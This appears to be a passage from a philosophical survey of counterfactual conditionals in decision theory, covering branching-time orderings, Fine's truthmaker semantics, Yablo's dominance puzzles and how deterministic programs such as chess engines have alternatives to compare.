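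The amount of shared past therefore has to take priority over the number of deviant actions. A second version of the game shows that this still isn't enough. Max and Maxine now flip their coins simultaneously after David bets, and he wins only if both coins match his bet. David bets heads, Max follows his rule and flips the two-tailed coin, and Maxine happens to flip the two-headed one. It seems that if Max had flipped his two-headed coin, David would have won. But in one history where Max does this, Maxine still flips the two-headed coin, and in another she flips the two-tailed one. Both histories share the same past with the actual one and contain one deviant action, Max's, so we could conclude only that David *might* have won. To conclude that he would have won, we have to prefer histories that change one person's action to histories that change two people's.

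In the resulting *rewind ordering*, we compare two histories with the actual one by going down this list until they differ. The nearer history is the one that:

1. shares more of its past with the actual history;
2. has fewer agents acting differently at the moment where it leaves the actual history;
3. contains fewer deviant actions.

For David's original game against Max, the comparison with g₂ is:

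| History | Moments shared with g₂ | Agents acting differently at the split | Deviant actions | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₃ | 2 | 1 | 0 | Loses |
| g₄ | 2 | 1 | 1 | Wins |
| g₇ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Loses |
| g₈ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Wins |

The first criterion eliminates g₇ and g₈, which branch off from the actual history when David nominates Maxine. The second doesn't distinguish g₃ from g₄, because in both only David acts differently at the moment of the bet. The third makes g₃ nearest, so David would still have lost. In effect, we go back to the bet, change it, and let everyone carry on as they normally would.

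### Maxine's coin

Now suppose David nominated Maxine and bet heads, and she happened to flip the two-tailed coin. The actual history is g₆, and we want to know whether he would have won if he had bet tails.

The rewind ordering ranks g₇ and g₈ equally, because each shares two moments with g₆, differs from it in one agent's action at the split, and contains no deviant actions. David loses on g₇ and wins on g₈, so he might have won.

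Many people would say that he *would* have won. Maxine picked a coin at random, so his bet did not influence which one she picked. The case resembles Morgenbesser's coin, which Michael Slote discussed in print in 1978. Canavotto and Pacuit respond to such cases with the *independence ordering*, which adds a criterion between the second and third. They call an agent unconstrained at a moment if none of the actions available to it at that moment is deviant. When two histories tie on the first two criteria, the one that keeps more of the actions performed by unconstrained agents is nearer.

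If we leave out agents who have only one thing they can do, which adds the same number to both totals, the comparison with g₆ is:

| History | Moments shared with g₆ | Agents acting differently at the split | Unconstrained actions kept | Deviant actions | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₇ | 2 | 1 | 1: the nomination | 0 | Loses |
| g₈ | 2 | 1 | 2: the nomination and the coin | 0 | Wins |

So g₈ is nearer, and David would have won. The new criterion makes no difference when David plays against Max. Max's rule constrains him when he flips, so his coin doesn't count, and g₃ and g₄ each keep only the nomination. As before, g₃ is then nearer by the third criterion of the rewind ordering.

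The rewind ordering is also sensitive to timing. If Maxine flipped her coin at the same moment as David placed his bet, the second criterion would keep the result of her flip the same, and he would have won. If she flipped it a moment later, he only might have won. The bet doesn't influence the coin in either case, so it is hard to see why the timing should matter.

The two orderings also give different results in the older expected-utility formula, which uses the probabilities of counterfactuals. Suppose David has nominated Maxine, stands to win $10 or lose $50, and now knows about her two coins. He thinks the coins are equally likely and that he has a 20 per cent chance of betting tails. Betting tails should be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20.

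On the independence ordering, "if I bet tails, I would win" is true exactly when Maxine is going to flip the two-tailed coin. Its probability is 0.5, and the formula gives −20. On the rewind ordering, the conditional is false whenever he bets heads, because the histories where he bets tails and wins are tied with those where he bets tails and loses. It is true only if he actually bets tails and wins, since the actual history is always nearest to itself. That has a probability of 0.1, and so does "if I bet tails, I would lose":

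Tails: 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = −4

Heads: 0.4 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −16

David would prefer tails just because he is less likely to choose it. So a decision theorist who adopts the rewind ordering also needs chances, as in Lewis's 1981 formula.

The independence ordering provides what the formula requires here, but it treats an agent with no rule as unaffected by what others do. Suppose that 70 per cent of the time, Maxine picks the coin that matches the bet she has just heard. Neither coin is deviant, so the ordering keeps her coin the same when we change the bet, even though the bet influences her.

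Tomasz Placek and Thomas Müller proposed a stricter test in 2007, using branching space-times. On their test, two events are independent if they are too far apart for a signal to travel between them. This physical criterion is clear, but as they acknowledge, it rarely applies to everyday situations such as two people betting in the same room. If we appeal to causal influence instead, we can no longer use these counterfactuals to explain what causal influence is. A decision theorist may not mind, if agents can learn what influences what in some other way.

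### When a later choice changes an earlier one

The logic of the two orderings also differs. Let S mean "it is settled that". The following principle holds in every model that uses the rewind ordering:

(A □→ SC) → S(A □→ C)

Suppose that if A had been true, it would have been settled that C is true. Then it is settled that if A had been true, C would have been true. On the independence ordering, this inference still holds when A is possible at the present moment, but it can fail when A is no longer possible.

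In Canavotto and Pacuit's counterexample, a basket holds an apple, a banana, an orange and a grapefruit. Bob picks one of three slips of paper and receives the two fruits written on it. Ann then picks a slip for one of the remaining fruits. Neither has a rule for choosing a slip.

| Bob's slip | What Ann can pick |
|---|---|
| Orange and grapefruit (actual) | Apple or banana |
| Orange and apple | Banana or grapefruit |
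| Grapefruit and banana | Apple or orange |

Bob has taken both citrus fruits, and Ann has yet to pick. If she is going to pick the banana, the nearest history with a citrus fruit still in the basket is one where Bob took the orange and the apple, since Ann can then still pick the banana. In that history, it is settled that a banana is available to her. If she is going to pick the apple, the nearest such history is one where Bob took the grapefruit and the banana, so no banana is available. What Bob would have left therefore depends on what Ann picks, and before she picks, it isn't settled that a banana would have been available if there were still a citrus fruit in the basket.

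The independence ordering has a more obvious problem. If Ann picks the banana, the ordering implies that she would have picked it if Bob had taken a different slip, even though Bob might have taken the banana himself. Canavotto and Pacuit blame the labels, arguing that picking a banana over an apple is a different type of action from picking a banana over a grapefruit. They suggest that two menus of actions should share a type only if they are identical. Ann's picks after Bob's different slips would then have different labels, so none of them would count as kept, and we could say only that she might have picked the banana. They prove that the principle about what is settled still fails in some models that meet this condition, and they leave open whether the condition removes every counterintuitive result.

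The labels cause trouble in the betting game too. Suppose we call Maxine's actions "matching David's bet" and "not matching it". She has the same two options whichever way he bets, which satisfies the condition on menus. On g₆ she didn't match his bet. If we keep *that* action the same, the nearest history is g₇, and David would have lost.

We naturally prefer to label Maxine's actions by coin because we know that she picks a coin without regard to the bet. The ordering was meant to capture this independence, but the labels already contain it. Whoever builds the model therefore has to know what her action depends on before choosing the labels.

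### After somebody breaks their rule

In these examples, every agent who has a rule follows it on the actual history. Canavotto and Pacuit then consider a game in which Max also has a fair coin. David nominates Max and bets heads, but Max flips the fair coin by mistake. It lands heads, so David wins. Would David have lost if he had bet tails?

He would have on both orderings, because Max would have followed his rule. But this may not be right, because Max might have made the same mistake or a different one, or stopped following the rule altogether. Canavotto and Pacuit think the answer depends on why Max flipped the wrong coin. A passing lapse is no reason to expect another, but if his coins are mislabeled, he would probably have flipped the fair coin after either bet.

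The revised ordering therefore lets the modeller specify which deviant actions would lead to others. After the first two criteria, it favours histories that contain more of the deviant actions that the actual deviant actions would lead to. Suppose Max's mistake after a bet on heads means that he would also act deviantly after a bet on tails. The nearest histories are then those where he flips the fair coin, which can land either way, and the one where he flips the two-tailed coin. David wins in some of these, so it is no longer true that he would have lost.

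Game theorists disagree about a similar question. In one standard game, Alice can leave, which gives her and Bob 2 each, or stay. If she stays, Bob can end the game with 1 each or pass it back to her, and she then chooses between 3 each and 0 each. Suppose her rule is to leave on her first move and to choose 3 each if she gets a second, but she breaks the rule by staying. Bob's best move then depends on what she would do if he passed.

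In Robert Aumann's treatment, Alice's first move has no influence on her second, so Bob should pass and get 3. Stalnaker argues that since Alice has acted irrationally once, she may do so again, in which case Bob would get 0 by passing and should take the 1. Canavotto and Pacuit can represent either view, but their theory doesn't determine which one Bob should hold. The tree and the rule are the same in both cases, so he needs more information about Alice.

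### How much of the past to keep

Thomason and Gupta had combined Stalnaker's account of conditionals with branching time much earlier, in *A Theory of Conditionals in the Context of Branching Time* (1980). They give the past even greater priority than the rewind ordering does. When they compare two histories at a given time, any gain in similarity up to that time outweighs every difference afterwards.

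In a version of the game with only David and Max, it is true before David bets that if he bets tails, he will lose. He then bets heads, and Max flips the two-tailed coin. Thomason and Gupta judge that "if David had bet tails, he would have lost" is now false. Max's flip is already in the past, and if we keep it the same, a bet on tails wins.

Canavotto and Pacuit disagree. They think that, given Max's rule, it would be perfectly natural to tell David afterwards that he would still have lost. In their view, Thomason and Gupta hold the past fixed up to the time when somebody utters the sentence, but should hold it fixed only up to the time the if-clause is about. They also point out that holding the past fixed up to the utterance would make the conditional false whether Max chose the coin to beat David or picked it at random. Intuitively, it is false only if he picked it at random.

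For a theory of choice, Canavotto and Pacuit's position seems better. Their orderings don't change as time passes, so a conditional that was true when David relied on it remains true when he looks back. On the other view, he could correctly conclude beforehand that tails would lose and afterwards that it would have won.

In *Towards a New Theory of Historical Counterfactuals*, Wawer and Wroński also look for the history that branches off from the actual one as late as possible, but they don't use rules of choice. A selection function picks one simultaneous moment on such a history. If several histories branch off at the same point, different selection functions can pick moments on different histories. For a fair coin that nobody tossed, "if I had tossed it, it would have landed heads" is true on some selection functions and false on others.

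They call a sentence true in a context only if it is true on every selection function and every history that passes through the present moment. As on Stalnaker's later view, "either it would have landed heads or it would not" is then true although neither half is true. They can therefore distinguish "would" from "would necessarily". They report a degree of belief of about one half in "if I had flipped the coin, it would have landed heads" and about zero in "if I had flipped the coin, it would *necessarily* have landed heads".

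The expected-utility formula requires the first kind of probability. Cantwell (2012) argues in *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory* that one can formulate causal decision theory with probabilities of conditionals, using a generalised form of Stalnaker's semantics on a branching-time structure. He works with indicative conditionals, such as "if I bet tails, I will win".

Wawer and Wroński set aside conditionals like "if I had bet tails, I would have won", which they consider notoriously difficult to treat in branching time. If David plays against Max, for example, g₃ and g₄ both branch off from the actual history at the bet, so selection functions can pick either. "He would still have lost" is then not true in the context, because their theory doesn't take account of Max's rule.

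They also set aside the "late departure" problem, which affects any theory that ranks histories by shared past. An example adapted from Rumberg and Lauer's *What if, and when?* (2023) illustrates it. John may take a train at one o'clock and arrive at two, or take the next train and arrive at three. He decides about each train shortly before it leaves, and in fact he takes neither. The history where he takes the later train shares more of its past with the actual one, so the rewind ordering implies that if he had come, he would have arrived at three. But he might just as easily have taken the earlier train and arrived at two.

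An agent comparing the options it has now avoids this problem, because those options all branch off at the same moment. The problem returns when an option leaves the timing open, as "visit Konstanz this afternoon" does.

### How much of a history the comparison uses

Canavotto and Pacuit rank whole histories, which are no more local than Lewis's worlds, but two of their criteria don't need whole histories. We can compare how much of the past two alternatives share with the actual history by finding where each one leaves it, and we can count the agents acting differently by looking only at what they do at that moment. The other two criteria count actions along entire histories. This can cause difficulties because, in their definition, every moment has a later one, so histories never end.

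The new criterion counts the unconstrained actions that two histories share. An agent with only one available action is unconstrained, and Canavotto and Pacuit include such actions in their totals. If the three players only wait after Maxine flips her coin, and waiting has the same label on every branch, then g₇ and g₈ each share infinitely many unconstrained actions with g₆. Neither total is larger, so the criterion no longer separates g₇ from g₈, and David only *might* have won. Canavotto and Pacuit get finite totals for their example because they count only as far as the coin flip.

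Deviant actions are less of a problem. Every agent always has a default action, so any history can continue from any moment without further deviant actions. If the if-clause is about a single bet, the nearest histories therefore contain only finitely many deviant actions. Counting deviant actions fails to separate histories only if the if-clause itself requires infinitely many of them, as in "if Max let David win every day from now on".

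This also means that the rewind ordering doesn't need whole histories for ordinary conditionals. Suppose the if-clause is actually false and, by some time *t*, every history has settled whether each clause is true. Any course of events up to *t* can continue without more deviant actions, so what happens after *t* can't change which courses up to *t* are nearest, and we can stop comparing there. In the original game, *t* is just after the coin flip, and the relevant course of events is just the nomination, the bet and the flip.

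On the independence ordering, where we stop can affect which alternative is nearest. With the original labels in the fruit example, suppose Ann picks the banana, and we ask which slip Bob would have taken if he hadn't taken the orange and grapefruit. If we stop after Bob's choice, his other two slips tie. If we continue to Ann's choice, the slip for the orange and apple is nearer, because Ann can still pick the banana.

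If we always stopped as soon as both clauses were decided, "If Bob had taken a different slip, Ann would have picked the banana" would be true, but "if Bob had taken a different slip, he would have taken the orange and apple" would be false. This is strange because the orange-and-apple slip is the only different one that would have left Ann a banana. Changing the labels fixes this example, but someone still has to decide where to stop whenever the totals would otherwise be infinite.

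The rewind ordering needs only a short course of events, so we can try to express it in Rumberg's transition semantics, which Rumberg and Lauer already use for indicative conditionals. They start with the transitions that have led to the present and add only those needed to make the if-clause true, considering every way of doing this. The conditional is true if, in each case, the main clause is true at the first moment when the truth of the if-clause is decided.

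They set counterfactuals aside, and their account would need extending even to handle David's forward-looking conditional. Just before he bets, the only transition is {nominate Max}. To evaluate "if David bets tails, he will lose", we add a transition to get {nominate Max, bet tails}. But Max can still flip either coin, so "he will lose" is false. We need a further stage in which agents take their default actions until the main clause is decided. This gives {nominate Max, bet tails, flip the two-headed coin}, and David loses.

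To evaluate a counterfactual, we first have to remove some transitions. After the game, the course of events is {nominate Max, bet heads, flip the two-tailed coin}. To see what would have happened after a bet on tails, we remove the last two transitions, add the bet on tails, and then add Max's default action. If several transitions would make the if-clause true, we choose one where the fewest agents act differently.

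This procedure gives the same answers as the rewind ordering in both of the original games. Against Max, David would still have lost. Maxine has no default action, so after the bet on tails we have to consider both of her coins, and David might have won. The procedure also has the late departure problem if we remove as few transitions as possible. To allow for both of John's trains, we would have to go back to before his first decision.

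The independence ordering is harder to express in this way. When we remove the bet on heads, we also remove Maxine's transition, because it starts from a moment that exists only after that bet. Flipping the two-tailed coin after a bet on tails is a different transition, from a different moment. To conclude that David would have won, we have to treat the two transitions as the same action. We could use their labels to do this, but only if we label transitions by which coin is flipped.

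## Partial states in place of worlds

Branching accounts need at least two continuations from the same past, and determinism allows only one. Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics, which he applied to counterfactuals in two papers in 2012, doesn't require more than one. In Fine's theory, a partial state makes a sentence true, and a counterfactual is about what would result from imposing such a state on the actual world. A state is something like a fact or a situation. The state of the carton being in somebody's hand, for example, leaves out the weather in Lima and everything else unrelated to the carton. Taking the beer is a possible state even if the actual past could never have led to it.

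### Exact verification

Embry (2014), in *Counterfactuals without Possible Worlds?*, distinguishes three ways for a state to make a sentence true:

- A state *loosely* verifies a sentence if the state can't obtain while the sentence is false. Somebody's sitting down loosely verifies "it is snowing in Toronto or it isn't", because that sentence can't be false.
- A state *exactly* verifies a sentence if, in addition, it is wholly relevant to the sentence. Embry suggests that this means having no irrelevant parts.
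- A state *inexactly* verifies a sentence if it is an exact verifier or has one as a part.

Having the milk in hand exactly verifies "they are holding the milk", but having it in hand while it rains in Lima verifies the sentence only inexactly.

Two states that can obtain together have a fusion, the larger state made up of both. Fine uses fusions to extend exact verification to complex sentences. A state exactly verifies "A and B" if it is the fusion of an exact verifier of A and an exact verifier of B. A state exactly verifies "A or B" if it exactly verifies A, B, or "A and B". A state exactly verifies "not A" if it falsifies A.

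Fine then adds a relation between a change t, a world w and a state u, which holds when u is a possible outcome of imposing t on w. His truth condition is:

A □→ C is true at w if and only if, for each exact verifier t of A, every state u that could result from imposing t on w inexactly verifies C.

To evaluate "if they took the milk, it would be fresh", we consider every exact way of taking the milk and every possible outcome of each, given the actual fridge. The conditional is true if every outcome includes fresh milk. The outcomes depend on the world w. In a world where the fridge broke down last week, for example, the milk would be sour.

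The definition still mentions a world but doesn't compare it with others. Neither t nor u has to be part of w, so we don't need a miracle or a different early universe to get from the actual past to the beer. If the outcome contains only a cold beer and the pleasure of drinking it, then "the early universe would have been different" and "the early universe would have been the same" are both false.

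However, the theory doesn't specify how much an outcome contains, and Embry notes that Fine says little about what it means to impose a change. Fine also wants the outcome relation to be broad enough to cover backtracking counterfactuals. So in Newcomb's problem, a full box could count as an outcome of taking one box even if the box is actually empty. A causal decision theorist would have to exclude such outcomes, just as Lewis had to choose which similarities between worlds matter.

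### The infinite row of gods

Fine's argument against possible worlds begins with the fact that logically equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds. If a counterfactual depends only on the worlds where its if-clause is true, we can replace the if-clause with any logically equivalent one without changing the counterfactual's truth value. Fine proved that this principle, Substitution, conflicts with other plausible principles in certain infinite cases.

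Bacon's *Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox* (2020) gives a shorter version of the proof and applies it to a puzzle José Benardete published in 1964. A man stands at the start of a path with marks at half a mile, a quarter of a mile, an eighth of a mile and so on. For each mark, there is a god ready to stop him there if he gets past the next mark closer to the start. The man could set off, but he doesn't.

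Besides Substitution, the proof uses three main principles:

- Entailment: if A logically implies C, then A □→ C.
- Disjunction: if A □→ C and B □→ C, then (A or B) □→ C.
- Infinite Conjunction: if A □→ C₁, A □→ C₂ and so on without end, then if A were true, all of C₁, C₂, … would be true together.

We count the man as passing a mark only if he also passes every nearer one. The argument then goes:

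1. If he had passed the quarter-mile mark, he wouldn't have passed the half-mile mark, because the first god would have stopped him.
2. If he had passed some mark but not the half-mile mark, he wouldn't have passed the half-mile mark. This follows by Entailment.
3. If he had passed the quarter-mile mark, or had passed some mark but not the half-mile mark, he wouldn't have passed the half-mile mark. This follows by Disjunction.
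4. If he had passed some mark, he wouldn't have passed the half-mile mark. This follows by Substitution, because the if-clauses of 3 and 4 are equivalent. Anyone who passes some mark either passes the quarter-mile mark or passes some nearer mark without reaching half a mile.
5. The same reasoning applies to every other god. So if he had passed some mark, he wouldn't have passed the quarter-mile mark, or the eighth-of-a-mile mark, and so on.
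6. By Infinite Conjunction, if he had passed some mark, he wouldn't have passed any.

But it is possible to walk a short distance, so supposing that he did shouldn't lead to an absurdity. Any one of the gods could be ready to act in this way, and it is hard to see why they couldn't all be.

Step 5 holds in Lewis's theory but step 6 does not, because Infinite Conjunction fails when there is no nearest world. For any world where the man passes a mark, there is a nearer one where he doesn't get as far, so the things that would have been true if he had passed a mark can't all be true together. An agent who listed the consequences of an option in this way could make a forecast that no possible course of events would fulfil.

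Fine thinks giving up Infinite Conjunction is unacceptable, since whatever justifies combining two consequences of a supposition A seems to justify combining infinitely many. Bacon adds that if each consequence has a probability of 1 given A, then by the usual rule for infinite sums their conjunction does too.

A theorist who follows Stalnaker in assuming a nearest world can keep all four principles, but must then deny that the gods could all be ready to act. Bacon gives up Disjunction instead, for reasons involving the probabilities of conditionals. So a defender of worlds can respond in several ways, but can't reject Substitution.

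Fine rejects Substitution. Passing the half-mile mark exactly verifies "he passed some mark", so step 4 would require that imposing this state results in his *not* passing the half-mile mark. Step 3 doesn't require this, because the last quarter-mile is a part of the state that is irrelevant to "he passed the quarter-mile mark", and the other half of the if-clause rules the state out. So step 3 is true and step 4 is false.

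Embry gives an everyday example of the same distinction. "If Sue took her pills, she would get better" may be true. "If Sue took her pills with cyanide or took them without it, she would get better" sounds false, although the two if-clauses are equivalent.

Bacon also describes a version of the puzzle that involves choices. Suppose that time has no beginning, and that every day a man can press a button. The button gives him a chocolate the first time he presses it and a painful zap every time after that. It seems that a rational man would press it if he never had before and leave it alone otherwise. But nobody could do this every day. If he never presses the button, he misses a chocolate every day. If he does press it, it must be his first time, and he should already have pressed it the day before. For any one day, we can say what a rational man would do, but those answers can't all be true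 of someone who faces the whole series of days.

### Options with many ways of happening

Fine's theory has trouble with a common kind of if-clause, one that can be made true in extreme ways. The theory counts a conditional as true only if the main clause holds for every exact verifier of the if-clause. Embry supposes that if it had snowed yesterday, he would have gone skiing. But a hundred feet of snow is one exact verifier of the if-clause, and he wouldn't have gone skiing in that, so the theory makes the conditional false. The same happens with "if Sue were to take some of these pills, she would get better", because one way of taking some is to take twenty-five, which wouldn't make her better.

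Requiring only one suitable verifier would be too weak, because "if it had snowed, he would have gone skiing" and "if it had snowed, he wouldn't have gone skiing" would both be true. Another solution is to ignore verifiers that occur only in remote worlds, but this brings back a ranking of worlds. Embry argues that ignoring them would also force Fine to give up either Disjunction or Infinite Conjunction.

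This is a serious problem for a theory of choice, because people rarely specify their options in full detail. The person at the fridge could take the milk and drop it on their foot, but they can still judge that they would enjoy the milk if they took it, because they don't expect to drop it.

### Worlds built from states

*Counterfactual Worlds* (Brast-McKie 2025) extends Fine's framework to conditionals about the past and future, and reintroduces possible worlds. Brast-McKie defines worlds in terms of states, times, a relation specifying which states are parts of others, and a "task" relation specifying which transitions between states are possible. He compares worlds at a single time, ignoring their pasts and futures, based on which states are possible and which are parts of others. With this comparison, he doesn't need to take either Lewis's similarity or Fine's relation of imposing a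 change as basic.

In the fridge example, we would compare the actual state at noon with a state in which the person has the beer in their hand. The task relation would then determine what could come before and after. Suppose it allows only transitions that obey our laws, and that those laws are deterministic. Then the actual state a moment before noon can't lead to the state with the beer in hand, so the past has to be different, as on Dorr's view. A decision theorist who used this account would still have to deal with Gallow's bet on the initial state of the universe.

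Brast-McKie's construction shows that a theory can treat small states, rather than whole worlds, as basic and still use whole worlds to evaluate counterfactuals.

### Two games with the same worlds

Yablo (2021), in *World Domination in Decision Theory and Formal Epistemology*, brings the distinction between states and worlds into the theory of choice. In his simplest example, there are two switches, Lefty and Righty. Flipping both wins $1,000,000, flipping just one wins a cent, and flipping neither wins nothing. You have to choose between two options:

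- A: flip both switches, or flip Lefty without Righty.
- B: flip Lefty.

Yablo first describes the game in terms of ways to carry out an option. He counts something as a way of doing A only if you do A *by* doing it. Getting rained on while you dance isn't a way of dancing in this sense, because you don't dance by getting rained on.

| Option | Way of carrying it out | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
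| A | Flip both switches | $1,000,000 |
| A | Flip Lefty without Righty | $0.01 |
| B | Flip Lefty | $0.01 |

One way of doing A wins more than any way of doing B, and no way of doing B wins more than any way of doing A. Yablo concludes that A dominates B.

He then describes the game in terms of worlds. In any world where you flip Lefty, you either flip Righty as well or you don't. So A and B are true in exactly the same worlds, and neither can dominate the other, even though the switches and the payoffs haven't changed.

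Yablo's other example is based on one of Fine's. There are infinitely many apples, one of which is special. You win $1,000,000 if you eat almost all the apples (all but finitely many), including the special one. If you eat almost all of them but not the special one, you win a cent. Option A is to eat almost all the apples, and option B is to eat almost all the *ordinary* apples. The two options are true in the same worlds, since one apple can't change whether you leave finitely or infinitely many. But eating the special apple can be part of a way of doing A, though not of a way of doing B.

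Yablo supports his preference for A with a principle from Hector-Neri Castañeda. If X is worth 1,000 and Y is worth 20, then "X or Y" seems to be worth more than Y alone. Now let X be eating almost all the apples including the special one, which always wins the million. X is better than B, so "X or B" is better than B. The ways of doing "X or B" are exactly the ways of doing A, so A is better than B. Yablo concludes that decision theorists are probably wrong to look for dominance only by comparing worlds, because this treats a better option and a worse one as the same.

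He argues against intensionalism, which doesn't distinguish between options that are true in the same worlds. The wider dispute continues. In Oxford in March, Fine and Williamson (2026) debated a view of this kind about facts and properties, called a "worldly conception of reality".

Yablo considers an objection about who controls the second switch. If you control it, you can choose B and also flip Righty, so either option can win you the million. Suppose a machine flips Righty half the time whichever option you choose. Each option is then worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0.01, or about $500,000. If the machine controls Righty only when you choose B, the two options no longer have the same possible futures, so a theory that uses worlds can rank A above B.

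Yablo replies that his argument needs only partial control, so that the lucrative way of doing A is neither certain nor impossible. Partial control explains how Castañeda's principle could apply, but it doesn't give someone whose chances are the same either way a reason to pay extra for A.

Lewis avoided the problem by restricting decision theory to an agent's narrowest options, the most specific ones she can carry out at will. If you control both switches, your narrowest options are to flip both, only Lefty, only Righty or neither, and you should flip both. Yablo objects that this makes a broad option as good as the best way of carrying it out, so "cake or poison" is as good as cake for anyone who would choose the cake. He thinks a theory of choice should recommend the cake.

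He also argues that "choose this, because done right it will make you rich" is better advice than "choose that, because it won't stop you getting rich". This is true, but a theory that uses worlds can explain why. Suppose that people who hear "flip both, or just Lefty" flip both 90 per cent of the time, while those who hear "flip Lefty" do so 10 per cent of the time. The first instruction is then worth about $900,000 and the second about $100,000. Giving one instruction is a different act from giving the other, and the two acts take place in different worlds.

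Yablo acknowledges that his view conflicts with how causal decision theorists usually calculate expected utility. On the theories of Stalnaker and Lewis, A and B have the same consequences in every world, so they have the same expected utility. He points out that some newer theories of counterfactuals do distinguish between equivalent if-clauses. Ray Briggs, for example, used Fine's exact verifiers in 2012 to extend causal models to if-clauses containing "or". But Yablo doesn't offer a worked-out decision theory.

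### Completing a fragment

Another way to use a partial description is to have a predictive model complete it. In self-supervised learning, programmers hide parts of recorded episodes and train a model to fill in the gaps. The model can then produce a plausible episode even from a fragment that describes nothing real or that proves impossible on close inspection. This is useful because, under determinism, counterfactuals about one's own choices often begin with something that couldn't have happened. The person at the fridge could give the model one fragment in which they take the beer and another in which they take the milk, and compare the completed episodes.

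An episode only has to continue until it settles what the agent cares about, so it needn't become a whole world. But it has to include the right information about other people, such as their goals and abilities. For example, "David bets tails and Max flips a coin" has no correct completion until we add that Max always tries to beat David.

In 1947, Nelson Goodman described the problem of deciding what to include. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that the match was dry and that there was oxygen in the room. It can't assume every other actual fact, because one of those facts is that the match didn't light. Goodman suggested keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with striking the match. If "cotenable" means logically compatible, it doesn't exclude enough, because a match can be struck and not light. If it means that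 the facts would still have been true if someone had struck the match, the definition relies on another counterfactual.

A plausible completion can also be wrong. Suppose the milk was fresh on 60 of 100 evenings and sour on the rest, and the person always sniffed it first and took it only when it was fresh. A model trained on those evenings would complete "they take the milk" with fresh milk every time. Using the values from the original example, the milk would be worth 10 and the beer 6.

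Tonight they have a cold and can't smell anything. The milk then has a 60 per cent chance of being fresh, so taking it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and they should take the beer. The model's completion is accurate about the evenings when they took the milk, but wrong about what would happen if they took it tonight.

They could check this by flipping a coin each evening to decide whether to take the milk, then recording how often it was fresh. On a causal reading, a completion is right if it matches what happens when something unconnected with the outcome causes the action. They could also correct the prediction by adding to the fragment that they can't smell the milk, provided the model has learnt why they used to sniff it.

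In Newcomb's problem, a model trained on earlier games would complete "she takes one box" with "she gets a million dollars" 99 per cent of the time. If the fragment also included the fact that the opaque box was empty, the model would complete it with "she gets nothing". An evidential decision theorist would leave the contents of the box out of the fragment, while a causal decision theorist would specify them. Both completions fit the record of earlier games, so the player couldn't learn which theorist is right by training the model on more games.

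## Where alternatives come from when the action is already determined

Someone has to decide that taking the beer is an option before a model can complete "they take the beer". On a branching account, an agent's options at a moment are the branches of the tree that start there, meaning the ways things can go on from that moment. This works only if the future is open. Suppose a program controls a robot arm at the fridge, runs on reliable hardware and contains nothing random. Its code and input allow only one output, say "milk". So either the program has no local alternatives, or its alternatives aren't physical branches.

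Programs whose actions are already determined compare options all the time, and the comparison affects what they do, so it would be awkward to say that they have no alternatives. A decision theory therefore needs another source of alternatives. It has to specify which ones the agent has and what would follow from each.

### Moves in a search

Given a position, a chess program generates the legal moves, works out how the opponent could reply to each, and scores the resulting positions. Suppose it compares two moves, counting a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9:

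| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Take a pawn with the queen | Overlook the queen | +1 |
| Take a pawn with the queen | Capture the queen | −8 |
| Castle | Advance a pawn | 0 |
| Castle | Win a pawn | −1 |

The program assumes that its opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Taking the pawn is then worth −8 and castling −1, so the program castles. With the same code and position, it would always castle. But to choose castling, it had to use the conditional "if I took the pawn, I would lose my queen".

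The alternatives here are labels in a search. When the program considers both moves, it represents taking the pawn at one time and castling at another, and both representations are part of its single physical history. There would be a contradiction only if it actually made both moves at once.

In chess, the rules and an assumption about how the opponent plays give a decision theory everything it needs. The rules list the legal moves and determine the position each leads to, and the assumption covers how the opponent replies. The program can consider moves it won't make without contradiction, because the rules don't mention its code. If it instead combined "I take the pawn" with a full description of its own code, and that code makes a different move, it could derive any conclusion, since in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

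Few other problems come with such rules. A robot that forages in a forest might compare lying low to save energy, hunting smaller prey and walking towards the sun. The forest has no sharp boundaries between these options, so a programmer or another part of the program has to construct the options. The programmer or program also has to work out what each one would lead to.

### Which decisions are available

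Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, describes a sense of "can" that is compatible with determinism. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they believe or want, but whether a hiker turns left or right at a junction depends on the hiker's beliefs and desires. Schwarz calls a decision available if some variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. In this sense, an agent can do something if an available decision would bring it about.

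The chess program can take the pawn in roughly the sense that it would have done so if it had valued a queen at half a pawn. Taking the pawn would then have been worth at least 0.5.

This definition uses counterfactuals to specify which alternatives an agent has. To apply it, we have to know what the agent would do with different desires and what each decision would bring about. Schwarz adds that we should probably exclude backtracking readings of these counterfactuals. So anyone who uses his definition still needs a theory of what follows from a decision.

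### Forks in a coarse description

List (2022) argues in *Special-science counterfactuals* that an agent can have several possible futures at one level of description even if physics allows only one. Psychologists and economists describe the world more coarsely than physicists do, so many arrangements of atoms count as the same state of mind or the same interest rate.

Each physical state produces one higher-level state, so each physical history has a corresponding higher-level history. Higher-level histories can branch even when physical histories are deterministic, because two physical histories can differ at every moment and still produce the same higher-level states for a while before those higher-level states diverge.

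List's own diagrams are larger, but four physical states are enough to show this:

| Physical state | Next physical state | Higher-level state |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | s₃ | Fridge open, hands empty |
| s₂ | s₄ | Fridge open, hands empty |
| s₃ | s₃ | Milk in hand |
| s₄ | s₄ | Beer in hand |

The states s₁ and s₂ might differ only in the position of a few atoms in the person's brain. No physical state has more than one successor, so there is no branching at the physical level. But the higher-level state, an open fridge and empty hands, can lead to milk or to beer.

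Suppose the physical state is s₁, so the person takes the milk. List evaluates "if they had taken the beer, they would have enjoyed it" by considering higher-level histories that the laws allow, in which the person takes the beer, and that match the actual higher-level history up to some time. The conditional is true if the person enjoys the beer in all the nearest of these histories. At this level the past is the same and no law is broken, so List doesn't need one of Lewis's small miracles.

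If several histories qualify, List lets the criteria for choosing among them vary from case to case. He doesn't always prefer the latest fork. For example, if someone's bag had been stolen yesterday, the theft would presumably have happened on a crowded bus in the afternoon rather than just before midnight.

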